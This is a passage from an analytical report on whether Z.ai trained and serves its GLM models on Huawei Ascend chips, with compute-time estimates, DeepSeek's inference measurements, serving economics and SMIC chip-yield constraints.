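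Huawei sells equipment for much larger clusters. It says customers can join Atlas 960 supernodes into a cluster of up to 512,000 chips, or a million with a more complex network (杨, 2026, *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*). Bloomberg's source mentioned several clusters at Z.ai but did not mention a network joining them.

Chips from different makers are even harder to combine because they use incompatible software and run at different speeds. If half the chips are twice as fast as the others and all receive equal work, the fast chips spend half their time waiting, and the cluster loses a third of its capacity. Developers can give the fast chips more text, but then have to keep adjusting the shares as conditions change. Different chips may also round numbers differently, so engineers can't assume that a mismatch between two results means a faulty chip.

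Several Chinese software platforms, including SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink, assign separate jobs to each make of chip, according to Cunningham. The easiest arrangement would be to give each make complete copies of the model, so that only gradients had to pass between makes.

Z.ai would have plenty of work for separate clusters. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model. Developers also have to test designs and datasets, train smaller experimental models and do post-training. For reinforcement learning, separate clusters can generate answers with their own copies of the model, so they don't need a fast connection to each other.

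## Which GLM models were trained on Chinese chips

GLM-Image, an image generator Z.ai released in January 2026, is the only model the company has clearly claimed to have trained entirely on Chinese chips. The evidence is much weaker for its language models, including GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware inferred from GLM-5.2 that Huawei supplied the gigawatt site, but it writes only that Z.ai "purportedly" trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

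### GLM-Image

Z.ai released GLM-Image on 14 January in partnership with Huawei. According to TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026), Z.ai used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, which contain Ascend chips, and MindSpore, Huawei's AI software framework, for everything from data preparation to training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026) adds that the servers' general-purpose processors are also Huawei's.

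*Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai presented GLM-Image as proof that developers could build competitive models without Nvidia or AMD chips. In the English part of one test, GLM-Image scored 95.24%, compared with 95.61% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 98.9% for Seedream 4.5. That score is competitive, but training an image generator is a much smaller job than pre-training a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so GLM-Image is not evidence that Z.ai could keep 10,000 Ascend chips working on one language model for weeks.

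### GLM-5

GLM-5 followed in February 2026. It has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. Z.ai trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. It used about 27 trillion for general pre-training and the rest for "mid-training", in which the model learned to handle longer documents and multi-step tasks.

*GLM-5*, Z.ai's technical report, has a section on running the finished model on Chinese chips. It explains how engineers compressed the model to fit on a single Huawei machine and made it answer faster. The section on training infrastructure describes how Z.ai saved memory and kept the chips busy, but it doesn't name the chips.

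The account of reinforcement learning contains some hints about which chips were used. For each new token, GLM-5 picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and concentrates on those. Z.ai found that some fast programs for picking them, including ones written in Nvidia's CUDA, sometimes picked different tokens for the same input. With those programs, the model got drastically worse after a few training steps. Z.ai switched to a slower but consistent function from PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework.

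CUDA programs normally run on Nvidia GPUs, so Z.ai probably did at least some of this work on Nvidia hardware. This isn't conclusive, because several Chinese chipmakers provide tools for adapting CUDA code. Z.ai also calls its training chips "GPUs", but this is weak evidence that they were Nvidia's, because it also uses the phrase "Chinese GPU ecosystems" in the same document.

The number format also hints at Nvidia chips. Z.ai generated the answers for reinforcement learning in FP8 to save time, and FP8 suits Nvidia's recent chips better than Huawei's. Huawei's 910C can't do FP8 arithmetic, and its 950PR, which can, was too new to have been used for much of the work.

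Both hints are about post-training. The hardware Z.ai used for pre-training, which takes far more text, is unknown. Z.ai may have used Nvidia chips it bought before the US added it to the Entity List.

### The claim about GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026. Digital Today reported that Z.ai trained it only on Ascend chips, but its source was Decrypt, another news outlet, not a document from Z.ai.

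Z.ai's own publications do not support the claim. Its page for the GLM-5 family on the code-sharing site GitHub, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists each model's size and explains how to run it, but doesn't name the hardware used for training. The opening of the launch post, *GLM-5.2* (2026), covers the benchmark results and the changes to the model's design, and doesn't mention Huawei.

*GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is stronger evidence because it draws on Z.ai's launch posts, model card and documentation. It lists Ascend-compatible software for serving GLM-5.2 and describes some of Z.ai's training software, but it names no training chip. SemiAnalysis would probably have noticed if Z.ai had announced there that it trained its flagship without Nvidia chips.

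Z.ai would also have had good reason to announce it. The company advertised its use of Chinese chips for GLM-Image in January and did so again for another model in August. It may have kept quiet in June to protect its suppliers from attention in Washington, but then telling reporters would have been odd.

Part of the confusion may be about what "trained" means. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5, and Z.ai writes that it introduced one of the main design changes "from mid-training". This suggests that Z.ai started from GLM-5's pre-trained parameters instead of training from scratch. If so, it could have pre-trained GLM-5 on Nvidia chips and then done all the new training for GLM-5.2 on Ascends, which would make the claim true only of the later stages.

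That narrower version fits Z.ai's faster move to Chinese chips in the spring and its reported plan to fine-tune GLM models on Ascends.

The claim may also have started with GLM-Image. eWeek called it a "major model" in its headline without mentioning that it generates images, so readers could easily mistake it for Z.ai's main language model. When GLM-5 came out a month later, some online commenters cited GLM-Image as evidence that Z.ai had also trained GLM-5 on Ascends. Others pointed out that Z.ai had written only about deploying GLM-5 on Chinese chips.

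Z.ai trained GLM-Image with MindSpore, but it used a PyTorch function in GLM-5's reinforcement learning, so at least that part of GLM-5's training did not run on MindSpore. People who say GLM-5 used both Ascends and MindSpore seem to be confusing it with GLM-Image. The PyTorch function is not evidence against Huawei's chips, though, because PyTorch can run on Ascends with an adapter.

None of this proves that the GLM-5.2 claim came from GLM-Image. The claim remains unconfirmed, and it seems less likely that Z.ai did all the pre-training on Ascends than that it used them only for the later stages. Z.ai's training history is therefore weaker evidence that Huawei is the site's supplier than Tom's Hardware suggests. Huawei's much larger production is a better reason to think so.

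### GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Only its post-training was new. For reinforcement learning, Z.ai used its own framework, slime, with Megatron to update the parameters and SGLang to generate answers. Nvidia developed Megatron, but developers have adapted it to other chips, including Ascends, so the software does not show which chips Z.ai used.

GLM-5.3-Flash, released later that month, is a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, of which it uses 18 billion per token. Z.ai's announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, says the model's preview version had been "running entirely on Chinese AI chips". Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* specifies that Chinese chips handled all the requests during the test period. This claim is about serving the model, though the second half of Yicai's headline, which credits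 domestic chips with "all compute power", could easily be read as including training.

Z.ai announced its current flagship, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. According to Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, Z.ai continued training the GLM-5 base model with a new design. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice, and the last 24 run once. Each token therefore goes through 106 layer passes instead of 78, which requires about 36% more calculation with almost no increase in the number of parameters. Maier describes the method in detail but doesn't mention the training hardware.

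| Model | Released (2026) | Parameters (in use per token) | Training tokens | Claim about Chinese chips | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | January | Image generator | — | Ascend servers and MindSpore | Data preparation and training |
| GLM-5 | February | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | Adapted to seven Chinese platforms | Serving |
| GLM-5.1 | Between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 | 744 billion (40 billion) | — | None on Z.ai's GitHub page | — |
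| GLM-5.2 | June | 744 billion (40 billion) | Undisclosed | Ascend only, according to press reports | "Training", stages unspecified |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Same base as GLM-5.2 | Same base as GLM-5.2 | None in SemiAnalysis' profile | — |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 320 billion (18 billion) | — | Preview ran only on Chinese chips | Serving |
| GLM-5.4 | November | About 750 billion | Continued from GLM-5 | None in Maier's account | — |

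The "undisclosed" figure for GLM-5.2 comes from Nvidia, which publishes its own information page on the model.

All the large GLM-5 models probably come from a single pre-training run, the one for GLM-5. If Z.ai disclosed what hardware it used for that run, that would mostly answer the question for the whole family.

### How good the models are

GLM-5.3 was among the strongest Chinese models when it came out. In August, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 60 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as Moonshot's Kimi K3. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 88.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks completed by typing computer commands, up from 81.0% for GLM-5.2. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, it scored 28.3%, up from 4.6%. With tools, it scored 62.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields.

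Z.ai also compared GLM-5.3 with American models on its private coding benchmark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model completed 34.5% of the tasks, more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (29.5%) but fewer than Claude Fable 5 (39.5%).

Maier found no benchmark table for the full GLM-5.4 model in the announcement. Z.ai reports in its documentation that GLM-5.4 beat GLM-5.3 in 51.1% of comparisons and lost in 23.1%, but does not describe the tasks or how the results were judged. These models' scores reveal little about which chips they were trained on, because the same training should produce a similar model on any hardware that calculates accurately.

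### How long a GLM-5 run would take on Ascends

GLM-5 is the best model for an estimate because Z.ai has published both its size and its training tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × 40 billion parameters × 28.5 trillion tokens ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The time this would take depends on the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilization:

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization × 86,400 seconds)

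If the chips are Ascend 910Cs working in 16 bits, each would have a peak speed of about 0.75 petaflops, half its 8-bit speed. At 30% utilization, which Huawei reached on about 6,000 chips with a model of similar size, each chip would do about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day. A cluster of 10,000 would finish training in 35 days.

This is probably too optimistic. Huawei's cluster processed only about 243 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 136 days to train on GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens. Huawei most likely used 910Bs, which are half as fast as 910Cs, so 10,000 910Cs might take about 68 days. Scaling Cunningham's estimate for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 down to GLM-5 gives a similar figure, about 58 days. The simple formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, which probably explains part of the difference.

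| Ascend 910Cs | IT power at 1.5 kilowatts per chip | Time at 30% utilization by the formula | Time at the rate Huawei measured, adjusted for the faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 35 days | 68 days |
| 50,000 | 75 MW | 7 days | 14 days |
| 500,000 | 750 MW | 17 hours | 33 hours |

One cluster of the size Bloomberg's source described could therefore pre-train a model like GLM-5 in one to two and a half months, not counting interruptions. That would have been fast enough for Z.ai to pre-train GLM-5.2 from scratch on Ascends between February and June.

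The times for 500,000 chips are not realistic for a single run. To finish in 17 hours, the cluster would have to process about 470 million tokens per second. With batches of 8.4 million tokens, the size Huawei used for most of Pangu Ultra's training, it would have 18 milliseconds for each training step. Averaging the gradients alone would have taken about a third of a second in Huawei's cluster. Larger batches would help only up to a point.

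Failures would be an even bigger problem. At the failure rate and restart time assumed in the earlier example, a job on 500,000 chips would stop every six minutes and spend most of its time recovering.

Cunningham estimates that the final pre-training run accounts for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. If so, developing GLM-5 took at least 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. 10,000 910Cs would need about 176 days to do that many at 30% utilization, and nearly a year at the slower rate.

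### What more chips could change

A larger supply of chips would let Z.ai train a much bigger model. By the same formula, GLM-5 needed only about 55% more pre-training computation than GLM-4.5, which used 32 billion parameters per token and 23 trillion tokens. A cluster of 50,000 910Cs running for 90 days could do 6 to 13 times as much computation as GLM-5 needed. That would be enough, for example, to double the parameters used per token and triple the training text.

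Z.ai may already be working on a bigger model. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) quotes a member of Z.ai's operations team as saying the company had spent the previous three months scaling both the size of its models and the new layer-repeating design. GLM-5.4 is no larger than its predecessors, so the comment about size may refer to a later model. Z.ai also raised roughly $5 billion in September for the next generation of GLM models, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

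More chips would also allow more experiments. Before releasing GLM-5.4, Z.ai tried the new design on models with 1 billion, 4 billion, 30 billion and 750 billion parameters. At 30 billion, a version with repeated layers scored 30.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 19.2% for a version without them, though it used about 10% more training computation. Z.ai needs many such comparisons to find the few changes worth making in a flagship model, and a company short of chips has to choose more of those changes without testing them.

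The quickest gains could come from reinforcement learning. For GLM-5, Z.ai generated answers and updated the model's parameters on separate chips. The generating chips keep working through tasks while the training chips process the completed ones. The software periodically sends the latest parameters to the generating chips and discards answers from versions of the model that are too old. Even a site made up of unconnected clusters could add chips for generating answers.

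Z.ai reported that it made reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3 more than 2.3 times as fast by improving the software that runs it. For that part of training, the speedup had the same effect as more than doubling the number of chips.

Z.ai also needs its chips to serve customers, which limits how many it can use for training. TechNode reported in August that Z.ai was adding more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. In theory, that many 910Cs could pre-train another GLM-5 in one to two weeks, but the number of API users was growing very fast at the time, and many of the chips probably went to serving them. A full gigawatt site would hold about 530,000 910Cs. If Z.ai reserved 40% of them for training and research, as in its September example for investors, it would have about 212,000 chips for that work. Those chips could do five times the work of GLM-5's pre-training run in 8 to 16 days if Z.ai split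 the work into many separate jobs.

No public report links a released GLM model to the gigawatt site. Tom's Hardware writes that the site "will train" GLM models but doesn't name any it has already trained. GLM-5.2 came out about five weeks before the July report. Z.ai could have done some of the post-training for GLM-5.3 at the site, and more of the work on GLM-5.4, but it hasn't claimed either.

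Z.ai built both of its flagships since July, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, on a base model that it had pre-trained before the data center opened, so neither was the test of Chinese chips that The Next Web was waiting for. That test would require a new base model and a statement from Z.ai about the chips used to pre-train that model.

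## Serving GLM models without Nvidia

Z.ai can keep a large number of Chinese chips busy answering customers' requests all day, even without a new base model. This work, called inference, suits the chips better than training does. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in supporting inference but were struggling with training.

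### One long prompt and its answer

Suppose a programmer sends GLM-5 a 98,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, so processing the prompt (prefill) takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The chips can process the prompt's tokens together, so in the ideal case they read the model from memory only once, which is 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

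Decode needs only about 4 × 10¹³ operations, half a percent as many. But the model generates the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read 40 billion parameters again for each token. Over 500 tokens, they read 20 terabytes.

Dividing these amounts by a chip's peak speeds gives the shortest time that each part could take:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill: arithmetic | 7.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
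| Prefill: reading memory | 0.19 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Decode: arithmetic | 0.04 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Decode: reading memory | 5.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Neither chip could hold the whole model, and a real system would divide the work among many chips and serve many users at once. The table also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Still, it shows that arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode. The B300 has five times the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but only twice the bandwidth, so its lead is much smaller in decode.

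Training is more like prefill, because the chips process whole passages at once. It also requires all the chips to work together. In serving, each copy of the model runs independently, so a broken chip interrupts only that copy's users. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does the work of 2.9 to 3.3 Ascend 950DTs in serving, compared with eight to ten in large training runs.

### What DeepSeek measured

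Cunningham's ratios come from a model of the hardware, but in December 2026 DeepSeek published measurements from a working service. It released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips and said the system was already handling substantial production traffic on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and each user received about 138 tokens per second.

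DeepSeek also compared the Ascend with a rival chip that it did not name. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives the results:

| Per chip | Ascend | Unnamed rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, new tokens per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 |
| Decode, tokens per second | 7,409 | 17,840 | 2.4 |
| Revenue per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 |

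The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds on the Ascend and 205 on the rival. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) identifies the Ascend as the 950DT. It infers that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code supports only Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the Ascend 950. The GB300 in Cunningham's estimate is a newer and faster version of those Nvidia chips. Cunningham's ratio of about three is therefore close to what DeepSeek found, though DeepSeek tested only one model for two hours. The revenue figures also assume off-peak prices and, for the Ascend, an 80% load.

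The ratio changes with the number of users. DeepSeek published charts of decode speed at different loads, and a columnist read the values off them for 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*:

| Conversations per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend's share of B200 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
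| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight conversations per chip, both chips probably spend much of their time on fixed delays, such as communication with other chips, so the B200's better hardware hardly helps. With 256, the columnist thinks memory bandwidth and capacity limit the Ascend's speed. Slower arithmetic probably matters too, because the Ascend has half the B200's bandwidth but reaches only 36% of its speed. At high loads, the chips reuse each parameter for many users, which makes decode more like prefill.

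DeepSeek's service seems to run near the middle of the table. Each Ascend chip produced 7,409 tokens per second and each user received 138, so a chip handled about 54 conversations at once. The Ascend reaches 93% of a B200's performance only in a service that leaves most of its capacity unused.

Prefill is less sensitive to load. The Ascend stayed at about 37% of the B200's speed throughout the tests, although by the columnist's figures it has only 18% of the B200's arithmetic capacity. Some of the B200's arithmetic units were evidently idle, because DeepSeek sets up prefill to answer quickly and to limit communication between chips.

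### Reading less of the prompt

DeepSeek also avoids most of the prefill work. An AI agent that edits code resends much of the same text with every request, and 97.2% of the input tokens in DeepSeek's snapshot were repeats. The system stores the results of earlier prefill in a KV cache and loads them instead of recalculating them. Counting the repeated tokens, each Ascend handled about 930,000 input tokens per second, according to ifeng, or 36 times as many as without the cache.

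According to 华尔街见闻, DeepSeek has more than 100 petabytes of storage for the cache, and keeps data from agents for three days and from chatbots for seven. A site that serves models this way needs fast storage as well as accelerators.

DeepSeek charges 0.02 yuan per million repeated tokens and 1 yuan per million new ones, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026). At those prices, a chip that handles 36 times as many input tokens earns only about 70% more from them.

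虎嗅网 also calculates that Ascends make financial sense if their total cost per chip is less than 37.1% of the Nvidia chip's, since they bring in 37.1% as much money. They would miss that target on purchase price alone at the prices Epoch AI assumes, because a 950DT at about $20,000 is half the price of a B300 at about $40,000. But Z.ai can't legally buy the Nvidia chips, so it only has to compare Ascends with other Chinese chips or with having no extra capacity.

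### Energy per token

Energy use matters more than chip price once a site reaches its power limit. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, while a 910C uses about three times as much. If he is right, replacing 910Cs with 950DTs would roughly triple the tokens Z.ai's site could generate with the same power.

The 950DT may be less efficient than that. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power for each 950DT planned at Horinger, and about 2.1 kilowatts for each B300, based on Colossus 2's average computing capacity per megawatt. If the Nvidia chip generates three times as many tokens, the 950DT uses about two and a half times as much energy per token. Epoch AI had to assume how much power the Ascends need, so this isn't a measurement either. DeepSeek could settle the question by publishing its machines' power use and speed.

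### From DeepSeek's 16,000 chips to one cluster

Cunningham also estimated how much text the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips reportedly allocated to DeepSeek could process. The totals include both the prompts and the answers. His realistic figures allow for network delays, failures and uneven demand. The figures for 10,000 chips are simply 62.5% of his:

| | 16,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
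| Power | 23 MW | 14 MW |
| V4 Flash, theoretical | 24 trillion tokens a day | 15 trillion |
| V4 Flash, realistic | 11–17 trillion | 7–11 trillion |
| V4 Pro, theoretical | 6.9 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| V4 Pro, realistic | 3.1–4.8 trillion | 1.9–3.0 trillion |

Scaling down in proportion assumes that Z.ai has the same chips, runs models that need as much work per token, and loses the same share of time. GLM-5.3-Flash would probably be closer to the V4 Flash figures, and the full GLM-5.3 to the V4 Pro figures. Proportional scaling itself is fairly safe, because a serving cluster contains many independent copies of the model.

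Cunningham estimated July demand for DeepSeek's API and enterprise products at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. One cluster of the size Bloomberg's source described could therefore have served most or all of that demand with V4 Flash.

Caching greatly increases token counts, though. Cunningham's theoretical figure for V4 Flash works out at 1.5 billion tokens a day per chip. At the speeds DeepSeek measured, an Ascend doing only prefill could process 2.2 billion new tokens a day, or 80 billion tokens in total if 97.2% of them were repeats read from the cache. DeepSeek reported in October that a single cluster was processing 155 trillion tokens a day, according to 华尔街见闻. That total would be much less impressive if most of the tokens came from the cache.

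### How Z.ai adapted GLM

Z.ai had to change how its models run before it could serve them efficiently on Chinese chips. *GLM-5* describes these changes, using Huawei's Atlas servers as the example.

Z.ai first changed the number formats, storing the experts, which contain most of the model's parameters, as 4-bit integers and most of the rest as 8-bit integers. The model would take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little more for the 8-bit parts. The smaller model fits on one server and decodes faster because the chips read fewer bytes for every token. Rounding can make a model less accurate, especially when a few values are much larger than the rest, so Z.ai used methods that reduce the effect of those outliers.

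Newer Ascend chips need less of this work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, says that the 950DT can run DeepSeek's published 8-bit and 4-bit parameters without conversion.

Z.ai also rewrote parts of the operator library, which contains the kernels that run on the chip. It combined 13 small operations into one. When such operations run separately, the chip may have to write each result to memory and read it back for the next operation. Z.ai wrote another kernel that scores earlier tokens and picks the most relevant ones in a single operation, reading memory while it calculates.

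The third set of changes was to the inference engine, the software that receives requests and schedules work on the chips. Z.ai adapted two existing engines, vLLM and SGLang, so that they:

- prepare the next step while the chip's latest results are still being copied to the server's main processor;
- keep cached prompt data in the server's ordinary memory as well as on the accelerators;
- let the model propose several tokens per step, so that one reading of the parameters can produce more than one token.

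Z.ai says that with these changes, one Chinese server has "performance comparable to dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of serving long texts. It doesn't name the GPUs it compared or give the speeds, so DeepSeek's later measurements are much better evidence of how the chips perform.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

If the same chips handle both prefill and decode, a long new prompt can delay answers that other users are already receiving. Z.ai describes this problem in its account of reinforcement learning for GLM-5, where the model reads long histories between short stretches of writing. The company put the two steps on separate chips so that writing could continue steadily. That part of the document doesn't mention Chinese chips, but Z.ai later used the same arrangement on its cluster of roughly 100,000 Chinese chips.

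The prefill and decode chips don't need the same network. DeepSeek uses ordinary eight-chip servers for prefill and supernodes of 64 to 128 chips for decode, according to 华尔街见闻. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to read at every decode step. In prefill, each expert already has plenty of tokens to process, so spreading them further would mostly add communication.

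Smaller setups can also divide the work. In an example from the vLLM documentation, four chips in one 950DT server do prefill and the other four do decode. Z.ai could therefore use cheaper servers for part of its serving and keep the supernodes for decode and training.

### What XCore Sigma adds

On 21 July, Z.ai completed its purchase of XCore Sigma, which came out of the compiler laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute, according to 证券时报. Its software has three main parts:

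- Compilers translate a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip and can combine small operations into larger ones.
- Runtimes allocate memory and start the calculations while the model is running.
- Inference engines group users' requests, manage the caches and assign work to the chips.

With this software, developers can keep one version of a model and let the compiler produce the code for each make of chip. Without it, engineers have to write and tune the most important programs separately for each make. Z.ai had already adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese platforms with help from the chip companies, so it didn't need XCore Sigma just to make the models run. But each new model design can require more work on all seven platforms. GLM-5.4, which runs some layers twice, is a likely example.

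Automatically generated code is often slower than hand-tuned code. DeepSeek's public release leaves out one hand-tuned program, and the 钛媒体 columnist reports that this makes one decode operation 5–10% slower. Z.ai may therefore still write its most heavily used programs by hand and rely on compilers for the rest. Chang gives no figures for how much XCore Sigma's software improves chip use or lowers costs. Without measurements of GLM before and after the purchase, it is hard to judge how much capacity the company added.

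DeepSeek's code could also help Z.ai, since anyone may use it, but it is not a complete service. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) quotes Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID research institute, as saying that DeepSeek had not released all of the software for distributed caching, coordinating prefill and decode, or balancing load between copies of the model.

### Why Z.ai needed the capacity

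In 2026, Z.ai's business changed from installing models on customers' computers to charging customers to use models on its own computers. API and platform sales rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million in the first half of 2026, according to 李, and made up 86.5% of revenue. Coding drove much of the growth because it uses so many tokens, as 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) notes.

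By late August, Z.ai was processing more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, and its average API price had roughly doubled. It also raised the prices of its coding subscriptions. When prices and sales both rise this fast, supply is usually short, though customers may also have paid more because the models had improved.

Z.ai also cut its inference cost per token by about 80% over the same period, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). A 40-fold increase in tokens at a fifth of the cost per token would still raise inference spending eightfold. Better software reduced the number of chips Z.ai needed, but demand grew much faster.

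The growth continued after June. Z.ai had annualized revenue of $1.6 billion in August and was aiming for $2.4 billion by the end of the year, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱2026上半年超去年全年营收，不及市场预期凸显竞争压力*, and it raised the target to $3 billion in September.

Some analysts had expected more, and 吕 notes that meeting banks' forecasts required 4 billion to 7.5 billion yuan of revenue in the second half. If sales stayed at August's level for the rest of the year, the API platform alone would bring in about 5 billion yuan, so the lower forecasts were achievable.

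Other developers were also struggling to keep up. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and paused new subscriptions the same month. On 1 September, 吕 wrote that a shortage of computing power was still limiting the supply of AI in China. The pressure on Z.ai seems to have eased by mid-September.

### Training or serving

According to the July coverage, the site is for both training and serving. The analysts quoted in 证券时报 link the data center to large-scale training and XCore Sigma to cheaper inference, but their comments come from what is probably a handout and may reflect how Z.ai wanted to present the site.

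In July, Z.ai needed chips more urgently for serving than for training. Customers were paying for every extra token it could supply. It could also start serving with small groups of chips as they arrived, while a large training run would have had to wait for a whole cluster.

At DeepSeek's revenue per chip of 117.9 yuan an hour, a 950DT earns about 1 million yuan ($150,000) a year. Z.ai would need only about 10,600 of them to earn $1.6 billion, and they would draw about 19 megawatts of the full gigawatt. Z.ai almost certainly earns much less per chip. If the roughly 100,000 chips serving GLM-5.3-Flash had worked throughout August and earned all of the platform's revenue that month, each would have brought in about 12 yuan an hour. Even at that rate, Z.ai would need nearly $11 billion a year in sales, more than three times its target, to keep a gigawatt of 665,000 chips busy serving models.

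Z.ai is therefore likely to use most of the early capacity for serving, then give a larger share to training and research as the site fills. In its September example for investors, Z.ai also gave serving the larger share. If Z.ai still has older Nvidia chips, moving more requests to Chinese chips could also free them for training.

The division can change over time. Cunningham notes that one group of chips can handle users' requests while testing models and generating training data. Z.ai could move chips to testing and data generation when fewer customers are online, without waiting for a new cluster.

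## Whether China can make enough chips to fill such sites

It is hard for Z.ai to buy enough chips. A full gigawatt would take about 665,000 Ascends like the ones at Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, produced about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and would produce 1.5 million in 2026. One site could use almost half of the 2026 output, and Z.ai has to compete for it with much richer companies.

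### From wafer to rack

SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, printing many identical dies on each 30-centimetre silicon wafer. A memory maker builds the memory separately. A packaging company then mounts the dies and memory side by side, and Huawei puts the finished chips into servers and racks. The scarcest part limits how many chips can be finished, because logic dies are useless without memory to go with them.

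SMIC's machines are older than TSMC's because of US export controls, so it has to expose the same layer several times to print very fine circuits. This slows production and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

But SMIC can process a lot of wafers. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that its capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre class (which TSMC began making in 2018) or better would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative, and the figures exclude the factories Huawei is building for itself.

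### Why large dies fail more often

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C. Epoch AI shows how steep the effect is with the example of a Huawei phone processor that has an area of 137 square millimetres. Suppose 70% of these processors work. A die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that chipmakers can print, covers as much silicon as 5.8 phone processors, and all of that silicon has to be free of defects:

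0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

Only 12% of the large dies would work. The same calculation for Huawei's AI chips, allowing for incomplete dies at the edge of the wafer, gives:

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
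| Largest printable | about 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Each Ascend needs two dies, so a wafer would yield about 25 of the 950s but only seven 910Cs. The 70% is Epoch AI's assumption, not a figure from SMIC. Patel and colleagues describe SMIC's yields on this class of chip as poor, but designers can sometimes switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest.

SMIC still seems to have enough wafers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of chips fail during packaging, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies, or roughly 4,500 wafers a month at the yield in the table. That is about 7% of SMIC's forecast capacity. If there were more than twice as many defects, at 0.6 per square centimetre, the share would rise to 29%, which is high but still possible. Patel and colleagues also concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck by the end of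 2025.

However, according to Huxiu, the senior Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said in September 2026 that China's advanced chip capacity, which both Ascends and phones need, could not keep up with demand. He added that Huawei could broadly meet its current phone orders. Yu gave no figures, so his remarks don't show whether SMIC's yields are much lower than these calculations assume or whether SMIC's other customers are taking most of the wafers.

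### The memory shortage

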